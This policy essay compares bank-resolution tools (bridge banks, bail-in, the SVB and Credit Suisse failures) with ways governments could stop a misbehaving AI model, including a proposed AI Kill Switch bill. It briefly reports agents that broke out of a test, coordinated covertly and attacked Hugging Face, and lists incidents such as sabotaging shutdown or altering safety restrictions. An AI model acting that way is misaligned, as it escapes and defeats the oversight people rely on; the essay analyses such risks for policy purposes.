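Aviation regulators did something similar with the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner whose flight-control software contributed to two fatal crashes. Perez recounts that China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019, the European regulator followed the next day, and the US regulator was the last of the main authorities to act, on 13 March. They acted on preliminary evidence, before anyone had established the cause. Airlines kept flying because they had other aircraft. The US regulator never set a date for the planes' return. It lifted its ban in November 2020, after specifying the repairs each plane needed before it could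 fly again.

An AI bridge would need at least four things, though nobody has built one and this list is an inference.

The first is a substitute model that officials have tested in advance and that doesn't share the fault. The bridge would also need the legal right to use it. That right is easy to get for an older version, which belongs to the same developer, but a rival would have to agree to a price and to extra work at short notice.

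A rival that took over running the model may also lack spare computing capacity, so the arrangement could let it use the stopped developer's computers. The FDIC similarly plans to rely on a failed bank's staff, buildings and systems, because it couldn't run a giant bank with its own.

Customers' data is harder to hand over. The substitute needs their documents, instructions and settings, but some of what the old model leaves behind may be dangerous. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a board they had set up themselves. A substitute that read notes like these might continue the work that officials had tried to stop, so somebody would have to check them first. Versions that customers had adapted from the old model might also have to be withdrawn, since they could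 have inherited its fault.

Finally, someone needs the authority to act. A careful developer whose model has misbehaved can probably run the bridge itself. If the developer's managers hid the misconduct, an outside receiver would have to replace them while keeping the engineers, as the FDIC would at a bank. The receiver would need to know enough about AI to tell whether the engineers were following orders.

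A bridge could also reduce the penalty for the developer. Shareholders in a failed bank lose their investment even though the bank's services continue, but an AI developer that moves its customers to an older version of the same model still receives their payments. The threat of a shutdown would then be more believable but would deter the developer less. A fine could restore the deterrent, and so could moving customers to a rival's model, because some would never return.

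The bridge would be least useful for a model that no substitute can match. Suppose a model does $50 million of work a day, would take 90 days to repair, and would do an expected $1.5 billion of harm if left on during that time. Stopping it without a substitute would cost users $4.5 billion, so a regulator would leave it running. If a substitute could do 80% of the work, users would lose $900 million, and the regulator would stop the model. If the substitute could do only half the work, users would lose $2.25 billion, and the regulator would leave the model running.

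A model far ahead of its competitors is the hardest to sanction because no other model can take over some of its tasks, and its misconduct might also do the most harm. A bridge company for a failed bank avoids this problem because it keeps the original subsidiaries. An AI regulator might have to let the model continue the few tasks that nothing else can do, under close supervision, and stop the rest.

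### What the law allows now

Title II can't cover this because it applies to failing financial companies, and the developer of a dangerous model may be neither financial nor failing. According to Perez, Congress has created no federal regime for stopping AI systems, and President Trump's June 2026 executive order on advanced AI doesn't specify who can order a halt.

Regulators can sometimes have a model destroyed. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, ordered a photo company called Everalbum to delete the models it had trained on users' faces without proper consent. The commission relied on the company's sworn statement that it had complied. Outsiders can't easily confirm such a deletion, because weights are quick to copy. The commission was punishing the company for how it had collected data, not for how the models behaved.

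The European Union's AI Act goes further. It lets the European Commission require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act also requires "high-risk" systems, such as some used in medicine and hiring, to have a stop button or something similar, but only the people overseeing the system can press it, and public authorities cannot.

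Perez examined forty AI laws, standards, international agreements and company policies and found binding requirements to stop a system, or a service that uses it, in seven. Two are in China, two in South Korea, and one each in the European Union, Vietnam and California. Only the EU Act, one of the Korean laws and the Vietnamese law provide for stopping a system in operation. The other four act on the service or on how people use it. None of the seven fully covers how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve and when the system can restart, and a bridge would need all three.

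The proportion, seven out of forty, is only a rough guide because it depends on what Perez counted. Nine of the forty are technical standards or company commitments with no legal force of their own, and thirteen are American state laws about companion chatbots. Perez also left out laws for particular industries, such as vehicle codes, though some of these give regulators real power to stop a system. California used one such law in 2023 to suspend the permits of Cruise, a driverless-taxi company, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. The small number of laws that can stop a general-purpose model is more informative. Only the EU's power to withdraw or recall such a model is both binding and aimed at the model itself.

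### How often anyone stopped a harmful system

Perez's finding that about 80% of harmful incidents involved no stop comes from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classified the incidents separately, using the same written instructions. Perez dropped 187 incidents in which AI was only incidental, which left 972 without a stop and 241 with one.

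Companies withdrew their own systems in 76 of the 241 cases that ended in a stop. Government agencies ordered 58 stops and courts ordered 41. Platforms or cloud providers cut off 34 systems, and automatic cut-offs inside the system stopped the other 32. These figures suggest that a reliable off switch matters less than having someone with the power and willingness to use it, at least for the kinds of incident in the database.

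Nobody stopped the system in 972 incidents. In 632 of them, a stop was possible in principle, but the legal authority (506 cases) or the technology (126) was missing. In the other 340, someone could have stopped the system but didn't.

Those 340 cases are the most relevant to whether threats are believable. Adding them to the 241 stops gives 581 incidents in which someone stopped the system or could have, and the system was stopped in about 41% of them. This is not a very good estimate of how often threats would be carried out, because in many of these cases nobody had threatened anything, and most of the systems were not ones that millions of people relied on. The figure also depends on judgements about what was feasible, and the two models' judgements on this matched in only 60% of cases. Their judgements of what, if anything, had stopped the system matched about 80% of the time.

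The 80% figure has other weaknesses. A problem that someone quietly prevented is less likely to reach the database. Perez also didn't count a withdrawal as a stop if it came after the harm was complete. In 2016 a security robot ran into a small child at a Californian shopping mall and continued its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but the incident counts as one without a stop, even though the withdrawal was a sanction and so matters for deterrence.

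The split between missing law and missing technology also depends on Perez's choice to classify harm from deepfakes and similar content as a legal gap, which greatly increases the legal share. He rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which the models had agreed and changed five, so agreement between the models doesn't guarantee accuracy. Only 120 incidents involved AI agents, and two involved a system that resisted being stopped. The database therefore contains little evidence about the systems that worry safety researchers most.

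### The AI Kill Switch Act

The closest thing the United States has to a general power to stop AI systems is H.R. 9917, a bill that Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers a system if it took more than $100 million of computing to develop, at American cloud prices, and the company offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Homeland Security would review these definitions every year. Personal, academic and non-commercial uses are exempt.

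The bill counts sabotage of a shutdown, concealment and large-scale harm as incidents. It also counts cases where a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or getting unauthorised access to its own weights. The company would have 15 days to report an incident.

Homeland Security could then issue an emergency order after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The order could require the company to cut off particular users or all users, stop the model from answering, or shut it down. The company would have to tell users, as far as practicable, how the order affected them, and preserve the weights and operating records. Officials would check compliance, inspecting the site if necessary.

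The company would have 48 hours to ask Homeland Security to reconsider, but the order would stay in force while the department decided. If the department didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. A mistaken order could therefore do a lot of damage before a judge reviewed it, but a developer couldn't keep a dangerous model running just by challenging the order.

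The bill mentions a backup but doesn't guarantee one. Anadolu reports that the government could require developers to move dependent services to a backup system or an earlier version. The bill lists this among several graduated measures, such as slowing the model down or disabling a capability, that Homeland Security must consider when writing the permanent rules. The department must also consider whether such measures could disrupt critical infrastructure. The list of emergency actions doesn't include a backup, but an order "may include" those actions, which probably leaves room for others. If the department wrote no rule on backups, it could have the power to stop a model before anyone had prepared a substitute.

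| | Title II, for a bank | The Kill Switch bill, for an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| What allows action | Default, or danger of default, that threatens financial stability | A listed incident that has already happened |
| Who decides | The Federal Reserve Board, the FDIC's board and the Treasury Secretary | The Homeland Security Secretary, after consulting two other officials |
| Who carries it out | The FDIC | The developer |
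| What keeps running | The subsidiaries, under a bridge company | Whatever the order leaves on, and a backup if the rules require one |
| Who bears the cost | Shareholders and unsecured creditors | Users and the developer |
| How it ends | Sale, winding down or return to private owners | Not specified |

The bill would make it much easier to order an AI developer to stop than to take over a bank, since one department could decide alone. But it would do less to reduce the disruption from stopping, which in banking is the main reason officials hesitate. A developer that knew its customers had no backup could therefore still expect officials to choose a mild order.

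The fines are large for a small developer but not for a giant one. A company could pay up to $2 million a day for most violations and up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. For a model that earns $500 million a year, or about $1.4 million a day, the higher fine is nearly fifteen times daily revenue. For a model that earns $50 billion a year, or $137 million a day, it is less than 15% of daily revenue, and the company might find it cheaper to pay than to comply. Defiance would still be risky, because the Attorney General could ask a court to enforce the order.

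It isn't clear that the bill would have covered the attack on Hugging Face, even though Lieu and Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the agents' role. The bill only covers incidents that happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and red-teaming means testing a system by attacking it in a controlled environment. The agents started inside a test and then broke out. A court might decide that they were no longer in a controlled environment, but the bill doesn't define the other kinds of structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) also notes that the attack involved a model OpenAI hadn't released, while the bill is aimed at systems that companies offer to others. This is a strange gap, because developers may well discover serious misconduct before release, when stopping a model doesn't disrupt service to customers.

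As of 26 November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended on 3 January. If it doesn't pass by then, he will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress, where Democrats will control the House. House Democrats had just elected him chair of their caucus, their fourth-highest post. He is drafting a separate bill on testing and audits. The rival FRONTIER Act concentrates on disclosure, audits and incident reporting.

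## Bail-in: deciding in advance who bears the loss

The FDIC's plan for a giant bank leaves the losses with the parent company's shareholders and lenders, so it works only if the parent has borrowed enough to absorb them. A *bail-in* writes down a failing bank's debt, or turns it into shares, so that its investors pay for its rescue. American officials would do this through the bridge company, while British officials could convert the debt inside the existing company. In both countries, investors know when they buy the bonds that this could happen.

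### The order in which losses fall

Shareholders lose first, as they would in an ordinary bankruptcy. Holders of contingent convertible bonds lose next. These bonds turn into shares or lose value when a stated event occurs, typically a fall in the bank's capital below a set level. They are supposed to strengthen a bank before it fails, but Zhang, citing his research with Albert Choi, argues that they don't keep large banks going in turbulent times. Holders of subordinated debt, who have agreed to be repaid after other lenders, are third in line.

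The parent company's senior bonds take losses next. They rank above the parent's other debts but, as in the FDIC's plan, absorb losses before the subsidiaries' depositors and trading partners lose anything.

According to the Bank of England's *Operational guide to bail-in resolution* (2026), British law exempts insured deposits, customers' own assets and certain wages and pensions from bail-in. No creditor should end up worse off than in an ordinary insolvency. Shareholders normally bear losses before bondholders, but authorities don't always follow that order. In 2023 Swiss officials wiped out Credit Suisse's contingent convertible bonds while its shareholders still received something.

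The order is useful only if the bank has enough of the right debt. The FSB (2015) therefore set an international minimum for total loss-absorbing capacity, which consists of a bank's capital and the long-term debt that officials can readily write down. Since 2022 the largest banks have needed capacity of at least 18% of their risk-weighted assets and at least 6.75% of a broader measure that isn't weighted by risk. Those in emerging economies have until 2028. In general, money that lenders can withdraw on demand or at short notice doesn't count toward the minimum.

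The FSB estimated that the requirement would raise the average borrower's interest rate by 2.2 to 3.2 basis points and cost 2 to 2.8 basis points of annual GDP. It put the benefits at 15 to 20 basis points of GDP even on its most conservative assumptions. The benefits come from making crises rarer and less costly, so they depend on officials being willing to impose losses on the debt's holders when a bank fails.

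### A worked balance sheet

Suppose a bank has assets of 100 and owes 82 to depositors and other ordinary lenders. It has 6 of equity and 12 of debt that officials can write down or convert: 2 of contingent convertibles, 2 of subordinated debt and 8 of the parent's senior bonds. If every asset counts in full towards risk-weighted assets, the bank exactly meets the 18% minimum. Bad loans then reduce its assets by 10.

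| Who has a claim | Claim before | Loss | What they hold afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | 6 | 6 | Nothing |
| Holders of contingent convertibles | 2 | 2 | Nothing |
| Holders of subordinated debt | 2 | 2 | Nothing |
| Holders of the parent's senior bonds | 8 | 0 | Shares worth 8 |
| Depositors and other lenders | 82 | 0 | The same 82 |
| Total | 100 | 10 | 90 |

After the loss, the bank has assets of 90 and debts of 94. Writing off 4 of debt would make it just solvent, but it would have no capital, and few people would lend to it. Then converting 8 of senior bonds into shares would give it equity of 8, or 8.9% of its assets, compared with 6% before the loss. Officials could instead convert only 5.4 of the bonds, which would restore the 6%, and leave the other 2.6 as debt.

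The senior bondholders break even only if investors value the new shares at 8. If nervous investors value them at half that, the bondholders lose 4 as well. Converting the debt brings no new money into the bank. It only changes who owns the bank's assets, which are worth 90 either way.

The 12 of debt is meant both to absorb losses and to rebuild capital, and the Bank of England sets its requirements by adding up the amounts needed for each. In this example, converting all the debt can restore a 6% capital ratio after any loss up to about 12.8. A loss of 15 would leave the bank solvent but with equity of only 3, so officials would have to convert other lenders' claims or find money elsewhere to restore the ratio. If the loss exceeded 18, depositors and ordinary lenders would start to lose money.

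A real conversion takes much longer than this arithmetic, because nobody knows at first how much the bank has lost. The Bank of England would like about three months to prepare. Over a weekend, it would suspend trading in the affected bonds, take the shares away from their owners and give bondholders provisional rights to compensation. After a final valuation, the bondholders would receive shares or the cash from selling them. The Bank of England has never done this, and it notes that bail-ins have been rare worldwide.

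The FSB's *2025 Resolution Report* (2026) says that the authorities responsible for 29 giant banks were broadly satisfied with the amount of loss-absorbing debt. They were less confident about converting it across borders, which requires them to comply with foreign securities laws and get foreign authorities to recognise the conversion. The FSB has set up a task force on these problems.

### What bail-in was meant to change

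Bail-in is intended first to let a regulator act without asking for public money. Officials can recapitalise a bank by imposing losses on investors who had agreed to the risk and received interest for it. As under Title II, officials may still have to lend the bank cash.

The second is that investors who expect to lose money watch the bank more closely and charge more when it takes risks. Suppose the bank in the example has a 1% chance each year of suffering the loss of 10. Holders of its convertible and other loss-absorbing debt, which totals 12, would lose 4, so they need at least 0.04 a year in extra interest to cover the expected loss. Investors who expect a rescue would need no extra interest. If the bank doubles its risk, the extra interest rises to 0.08 a year, which reduces the shareholders' return by about 0.7 percentage points. A risky strategy could earn more than that, so the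 higher cost may not restrain the bank unless investors also refuse to renew their loans.

Investors seem to have changed their expectations. Berndt, Duffie and Zhu (2025), in *The Decline of Too Big to Fail*, found that borrowing from professional investors became roughly 170% more expensive for the largest American banks after the financial crisis, adjusting for the banks' risk of insolvency. They infer that creditors now think a bailout is much less likely and expect to lose much more if a bank gets into trouble.

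This result is more encouraging than that of the study Suska cited in 2016, which found little change after the Dodd–Frank Act. The two are hard to compare because researchers can't observe how likely investors think a rescue is, and have to infer it from prices and a model of insolvency risk. Even if Berndt and colleagues are right, the change could come from any of the reforms since the crisis, or from the memory of Lehman Brothers. Investors may also still expect some help, since the paper describes only a decline in too-big-to-fail expectations.

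### Why a bail-in might start a run

Investors with long-term bonds can't ask for their money back early, but the bank's short-term lenders can stop lending. If they fear that the losses will reach them, they will leave before officials finish the conversion. During Cyprus's crisis in 2013, officials had to close the banks temporarily to prevent a run while they settled the terms of a bail-in. The final terms also took money from some short-term lenders and caused public outrage.

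The international standard is meant to prevent this by making long-term investors absorb losses first. American rules on the largest banks also restrict short-term borrowing by the parent company, so that few of its lenders can leave quickly. This helps, but short-term lenders may still run if the bail-in itself reveals that the bank is in worse shape than they thought.

*Rules Versus Discretion in Bank Resolution* (White and Walther, 2019) analyses this problem. In its model, everyone sees some public news about a bank, but the regulator also knows something about the bank's assets that lenders don't. The regulator can write down the bank's long-term debt to give its owners more reason to manage it well, since the owners of a heavily indebted bank have little reason to do so when most of the benefit would go to lenders. The bank also has to renew its short-term borrowing, and the lenders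 try to work out what the regulator knows from the size of the write-down.

This can go wrong, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the public news about the bank above is bad, and its short-term lenders think it has lost either 4 or 10, with equal probability. The regulator knows which. The equity and long-term debt that protect these lenders have shrunk from 18 to either 14 or 8, and the lenders will stay if they expect at least 10 to remain. If the regulator converts all the long-term debt to equity in both cases, the lenders can't infer the loss from its decision, so they expect 11 on average and stay.

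But a regulator who knows that the loss is only 4 would prefer a smaller conversion, because a small one would be enough to reassure everybody. Lenders who know this will take a full conversion as proof that the loss is 10, expect protection of only 8, and leave. A regulator who knows that the loss is 10 therefore also has a reason to choose a small conversion, even though the bank needs a large one. Walther and White (2015) concluded in an early draft that regulators with discretion end up "excessively weak".

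White and Walther propose leaving regulators free to choose when the public news is good and requiring a fixed, tough bail-in when it is bad. Contingent convertibles could have the same effect if a public event triggers them automatically. The rule sometimes converts more debt than necessary, and long-term investors will demand higher returns for that. It also needs a trigger that officials can't easily influence. Triggers based on a bank's accounts may not qualify if regulators can decide when the bank has to admit its losses.

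The paper also finds that the possibility of a bailout can make a discretionary bail-in work better. If lenders know that public money is available, they are less likely to run, and the regulator can fit the size of the conversion to the actual loss. Since 2008 governments have instead restricted bailouts while giving regulators wide discretion over bail-ins. The finding comes from a theoretical model in which the regulator cares only about the public good, so it doesn't account for the moral hazard that a politically convenient bailout fund might create.

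Stopping an AI model would send a similar signal, though a run on it would do less harm. Customers who leave because they expect an order to stop the model won't depend on it when the order comes, although they may all turn to the same few competitors. An order against one model may also make customers doubt the developer's other models, which gives officials a reason to choose a milder restriction than the evidence warrants. A fixed response to a publicly known incident would reveal less about what officials privately suspect. The Kill Switch bill lists the incidents but leaves the response to Homeland Security's discretion.

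### Making a developer pay

The AI equivalent of loss-absorbing debt would be money that a developer commits before anything goes wrong. The arrangements below for deposits and customer contracts are inferences from banking.

A developer could deposit money with a trustee before releasing a model and forfeit it if the model misbehaves. In the earlier example of a developer tempted to cut its safety testing short, the threat of withdrawal worked only if the probability that the government would follow through was above 0.2. A deposit of 60 raises the developer's loss from 100 to 160 and lowers the threshold to 0.125.

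The deposit works even better if the developer forfeits it for the misconduct, whether or not the government shuts down the model. With a 0.5 chance of detection, the expected penalty is then 30, three times the gain of 10, even if everyone knows the model will stay on. Taking the deposit doesn't interrupt anybody's work, so officials have much less reason to hesitate. But they still have to prove the misconduct, and a developer racing to release the best model may gain far more than 10 by cutting corners.

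A rule that takes the developer's deposit only if it withdraws the model would penalize the safer choice. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that stopping a misbehaving model costs the developer 40 and leaving it running costs 30. Losing a deposit of 20 would raise the cost of stopping to 60. A better rule would take the whole deposit if the developer leaves the model running and return 15 if the developer stops it promptly. Stopping would then cost 45 and continuing would cost 50, so the developer would choose to stop. The refund should also depend on reporting the problem, since a larger penalty gives a developer more reason to hide it.

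Customer contracts could fix compensation for a safety shutdown in advance, which would avoid disputes like those over Lehman's derivatives. Tying the payment to the customer's actual loss can weaken its incentive to prepare for a shutdown. Suppose a customer has a 10% chance each year of a shutdown that would cost it 50, so its expected loss is 5. It would buy a fallback that prevents the loss for 3 a year. If the developer promises to repay half of any loss, the customer's own expected loss falls to 2.5, and it no longer buys the fallback. If the developer instead promises a fixed payment of 25, the customer receives it even if it has lost nothing, so the fallback is still worth buying.

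Insurance would make payment more certain, since a developer that has lost its main product may be unable to compensate everyone. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) look to the nuclear industry for a model. The Price–Anderson Act of 1957 caps what American nuclear operators owe for radiation damage at the most insurance the industry can buy. Victims should get money quickly, but Kierans and colleagues point out that an accident could do more damage than the cap covers. They propose a similar arrangement for AI, in which a federal body would certify developers' safety practices and developers could earn a limit on their liability.

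Decker and Rauhut found that insurers, credit-rating agencies and courts increasingly judge nuclear operators on how well they manage risk, as well as on whether they follow the rules. Insurers of AI developers could play the part that bondholders are supposed to play at banks. But insurance moves losses away from the company that caused them, whereas bail-in stops investors from passing losses to taxpayers. Unless premiums respond quickly to a developer's conduct, insurance could weaken the incentive to behave well. Insurers also have very few past withdrawals of AI models to base premiums on. And nuclear liability insurance covers the harm a reactor does, so a policy against the harm of switching off a model would be a different product.

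An older suggestion is to regulate developers before their models cause trouble. Vipra and Korinek (2023) argue in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* that the most advanced models tend towards natural monopoly because they are very expensive to train and cheap to run. They suggest regulating developers rather like public utilities, with standards for safety and reliability, and urge regulators to recognise the models' growing systemic importance. They also propose that frontier developers make proportional safety investments, which resemble a bank's capital requirement because both grow with the risk and aim to prevent a failure.

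Money already spent on safety can't be used to pay anyone after a shutdown, however. A regulator would also need to decide what counts as safety work, since a developer could relabel ordinary engineering. A deposit is easier to check, and the developer gets it back if nothing goes wrong. But a deposit gives the developer little reason to be careful if it expects its misconduct to go undetected, whereas mandatory spending on monitoring would make detection more likely.

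### Work that money doesn't replace

By the time officials bail in a bank's creditors, the bank has already made its bad loans. The conversion determines who bears the loss of 10, and it prevents a larger loss by keeping the bank open. When a government stops an AI model, the stop itself causes much of the loss, because people's work doesn't get done. In the earlier estimate of shutdown cost, a sudden stop cost users $2.5 billion. If the developer compensated them in full, the loss would move from users to the developer, but the economy would still lose $2.5 billion of work, so a regulator who cared only about the total would be no more willing to order the stop.

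The developer can reduce the total loss by paying for a tested substitute and spare computers before the shutdown. In the same example, a good fallback cut the loss to $100 million. If there is a 5% chance each year that the government will have to stop the model, the fallback saves an average of $120 million a year, so it would be worth keeping even if it cost $100 million a year. Bank regulators require enough debt both to absorb losses and to recapitalise the bank, and an AI regulator could similarly require money for compensation and for keeping a substitute ready. The money for the substitute would do more to make a shutdown threat believable.

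Compensation still helps by reducing opposition to a shutdown. If an AI developer's customers expect quick and certain compensation, fewer of them will join the developer in lobbying against a shutdown order. This matters most when officials already think that stopping the model would be better for the public but fear the reaction. The developer will probably lobby harder, since it bears its customers' losses as well as its own. But it will have fewer allies and will find it harder to present its own interest as concern for hospitals and small businesses.

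## How the bank regimes performed when banks failed

After the 2008 crisis, the United States, the European Union and Switzerland gave officials tools for closing a large bank at its investors' expense. Several banks big enough to worry officials failed in 2017 and 2023. Only the closure of Banco Popular went roughly as the law intended.

| Failure | Tool available | What officials did | Who lost | Public support |
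|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banco Popular, June 2017 | EU resolution | Wiped out the owners and junior lenders and sold the bank to Santander | Shareholders and holders of about €2 billion of junior bonds | No public capital |
| Veneto Banca and Banca Popolare di Vicenza, June 2017 | EU resolution, which officials judged unnecessary | Liquidated both under Italian law and sold the good parts to Intesa Sanpaolo | Shareholders and junior bondholders, though many small investors got compensation | €4.8 billion in cash and up to €12 billion in guarantees |
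| Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank, March 2023 | FDIC receivership, with losses for uninsured depositors | Closed both, protected every depositor and offered loans to all banks | Shareholders and some unsecured lenders | More than $20 billion from the deposit insurance fund, plus emergency lending |
| Credit Suisse, March 2023 | Bail-in of the parent company | Arranged a sale to UBS | Holders of 16 billion francs of contingent bonds, and shareholders in part | A 9 billion franc loss guarantee and up to 100 billion francs of liquidity support |

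### Two decisions in one month

Banco Popular was Spain's sixth-largest bank, with assets of about €147 billion, including many bad property loans. In the spring of 2017 depositors withdrew money until the bank had almost no cash left. On 6 June the European Central Bank declared that Popular was failing or likely to fail. Overnight, the Single Resolution Board cancelled the shares and the riskiest bonds, turned the remaining junior bonds into new shares, and sold those shares to Santander, a larger Spanish bank, for €1. Branches opened as usual the next morning. About 300,000 shareholders lost their entire investment, while depositors and senior lenders lost nothing. Santander raised about €7 billion from its own investors to cover the bad loans.

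This is the best evidence that a resolution regime can work on a large bank. But it depended on a buyer willing to take on the whole bank in one night, so it didn't test whether officials could recapitalise a bank by converting its debt and then persuade customers to stay.

Less than three weeks later, the European Central Bank declared that two banks in north-eastern Italy, with combined assets of about €60 billion, were also failing. The Single Resolution Board decided that resolution was not in the public interest, because neither bank's failure would threaten financial stability. The case passed to Italy, which could liquidate the banks under its own law. The Italian state paid Intesa Sanpaolo, a much larger bank, to buy the good assets for €1. Senior bondholders lost nothing.

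Officials judged the banks too unimportant for resolution, the procedure designed to protect taxpayers, yet taxpayers still paid. This was possible because the EU applies two tests. The Board asked whether a failure would harm the financial system, while state aid rules let Italy argue that a disorderly liquidation would hurt the economy of the Veneto region. In a resolution, investors would have had to absorb losses of at least 8% of the banks' liabilities before the government could put in capital. That is roughly €4.8 billion on €60 billion, about as much as the state paid in cash. Some of that loss would have fallen on senior bondholders, and Italian banks had sold many of their bonds to ordinary savers.

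### Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) was the eighteenth-largest banking group in the United States, with about $200 billion in assets. More than 90% of its deposits were above the insurance limit, and more than 40% of its assets were long-term bonds that had lost value as interest rates rose. On Wednesday 8 March 2023, it announced that it had to raise money to cover losses. Depositors rushed to withdraw their money, and regulators closed the bank that Friday. By Sunday they had also closed Signature Bank in New York.

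Normally the FDIC may protect uninsured depositors only if that is the cheapest way to deal with the failed bank. On the Sunday, officials invoked an exception for systemic risk and promised to pay every depositor at both banks in full. Zhang puts the cost to the deposit insurance fund at more than $20 billion, compared with about $1 billion or less in a typical year. The FDIC later recovered much of this through a special charge on larger banks, so taxpayers did not pay directly. The Federal Reserve also offered one-year loans to eligible banks and accepted their bonds as collateral at face value, even if the market price was lower.

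Wealthy investors had lobbied hard over those few days. David Sacks, then a technology investor, demanded on the Friday that officials announce that "all depositors will be safe" and place SVB with one of the four largest banks before Monday. In November 2025, as the White House's AI adviser, he ruled out a federal bailout for AI companies. The two positions are compatible because protecting depositors differs from protecting a company, but people often find it easier to rule out help when they are outside a crisis.

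Zhang is only partly right that officials abandoned the plan for SVB's failure, a living will the bank had filed only the year before. The plan offered the FDIC several options, including selling the whole bank, and the FDIC did put SVB into a bridge bank and sell most of it to First Citizens, a bank in North Carolina. Officials did not rescue shareholders or the parent company's lenders, but they did abandon the threat that large depositors would lose money. Zhang also suggests that the FDIC could have used Title II, but as he notes, Title II excludes insured banks. It could have covered only SVB's parent company, which went into ordinary bankruptcy a week later, the preferred process under the Dodd–Frank Act.

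Abandoning the threat still mattered, because the large depositors were best placed to discipline SVB. They had left enormous sums in a bank with obvious losses, and they got all their money back. A company treasurer who saw this would have less reason to check the next bank's accounts.

### Credit Suisse

Credit Suisse, the second-largest Swiss bank, had been in trouble for years when SVB failed and Credit Suisse's customers began rushing to withdraw their money. The Swiss financial regulator, FINMA, had planned to resolve the bank through a single point of entry, the FDIC's strategy for the largest American banks. A year before Credit Suisse collapsed, FINMA approved its emergency plans and called them "effective and ready to implement".

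Officials arranged the sale of Credit Suisse to UBS, the only larger Swiss bank, over the weekend of 18 and 19 March 2023. According to Zhang, UBS was reluctant and bargained hard. It obtained access to central bank money and a state guarantee against losses on Credit Suisse's worst assets. The government didn't let Credit Suisse's shareholders vote on the sale, threatened to remove directors who objected, and waived the competition rules. The shareholders received UBS shares worth about 3 billion francs. FINMA ordered Credit Suisse to write down its contingent bonds, known as Additional Tier 1 (AT1) bonds, to zero.

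Holders of Credit Suisse's ordinary bail-in bonds lost nothing, although the bonds existed so that officials could convert them into shares if the bank failed. A plan prepared over a decade would have made these investors the bank's new owners. Instead, Switzerland ended up with one giant bank, whose balance sheet was about twice the size of the national economy.

The state support cost little. Bloomberg's *Credit Suisse Bankers Lose Final Bid to Win Back Bonuses* reports that UBS later ended both the loss guarantee and the liquidity backstop. The rescue was a success in terms of money spent, but the next threat to a giant Swiss bank will have to be credible even though no domestic rival is big enough to buy that bank.

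### The courts and the bondholders

Bondholders have contested the bond write-down in court for more than three years, arguing that shareholders should have lost everything first. The government and FINMA reply that the terms of the bonds allowed the write-down. In October 2025 the Swiss Federal Administrative Court ruled in a lead case that FINMA's order lacked a sufficient legal basis. FINMA and UBS appealed to the Federal Supreme Court, which suspended the ruling during the appeal, so the bonds are still worth nothing, according to Mondaq's *Credit Suisse AT1 Bonds*.

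Courts have mostly sided with the government on other claims. International investors sued Switzerland in New York for about $370 million. In July 2026 a US appeals court upheld the dismissal of the case because Switzerland had acted as a regulator and so had sovereign immunity (Bluewin, *U.S. Court of Appeals Dismisses AT1 Lawsuit Against Switzerland*). The Swiss Supreme Court has also rejected a claim for damages from the state and upheld the use of emergency powers in the rescue (Feller and Frey 2026, *Swiss Supreme Court dismisses another state liability claim after Credit Suisse–UBS merger*).

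Japanese bondholders have started a separate arbitration under a trade agreement between Japan and Switzerland. Khosa (2026) argues in *Credit Suisse AT1 Bonds* that the October 2025 ruling strengthens such claims, though Khosa's law firm is recruiting bondholders for a similar case.

In a decision published in October 2026, the Supreme Court also upheld the finance ministry's order cancelling or cutting bonuses at Credit Suisse. Executive board members lost all of their bonuses, managers one level down lost half, and those below them lost a quarter. A lower court had sided with the employees. Bloomberg reports that the Supreme Court refused to treat the bonuses as delayed until UBS had given up the state aid, because this would create "perverse incentives". The managers therefore remain penalised, which matters for deterrence because they had made the decisions. Bilanz's *Bundesgericht stützt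 Streichung der CS-Boni* (2026) asked what the ruling means for the bond case, which was still pending. It may mean little, because that case depends on whether the conditions for a write-down had been met.

The outcome will affect how much regulators elsewhere can rely on bail-in. If the bondholders win, officials in the next crisis will worry that a court may undo their decision years later. If they lose, investors will know that the order in which losses fall can change over a weekend, and they will want higher interest for that risk. Seeing this danger, European and British authorities publicly assured investors on the Monday after the rescue that, under their own rules, shareholders would lose money before holders of AT1 bonds.

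### Making UBS easier to break up

Switzerland's main response to Credit Suisse's failure is a dispute over capital. UBS's parent company owns its foreign subsidiaries and funds part of these stakes with debt. If a stake loses value, the loss comes out of the parent's capital. Suppose the parent values a foreign subsidiary at 50 billion francs, funds 45% of that with equity, and can get only 25 billion for it in a crisis. The 25 billion loss exceeds the 22.5 billion of equity behind the stake, so selling weakens the rest of the bank. If equity funds 90% of the stake, 45 billion is available to absorb the loss, and the bank can sell. Credit Suisse found it hard to sell foreign businesses partly because it had too little equity behind its stakes.

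The government wants equity to cover the whole value. On 23 September 2026 the upper house of parliament voted 29 to 16 for 90%, according to APA's *UBS-Niederlage in Kapitalstreit in Schweizer Parlament* (2026). Two days earlier, UBS's chief executive, Sergio Ermotti, had called it "bearable" to meet part of the requirement with AT1 bonds, the kind of bond FINMA wiped out at Credit Suisse, according to Swissinfo's *Grudging UBS support for capital compromise before vote* (2026).

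A committee of the Swiss parliament's lower house backed a 90% capital plan for UBS on 24 November. Realtid's *Bakslag för UBS* reports that the plan passed by 13 votes to 12 and that the government's 100% proposal lost by 17 to 7. UBS says the rule would require another $16 billion of capital. The full lower house votes in December, and if it changes the text the dispute will run into 2027, according to Reuters' *Swiss parliamentary committee backs 90% capital plan for UBS*. UBS has hinted that it may move its headquarters abroad, and a large AI developer could make the same threat to a government that tried to impose strict rules.

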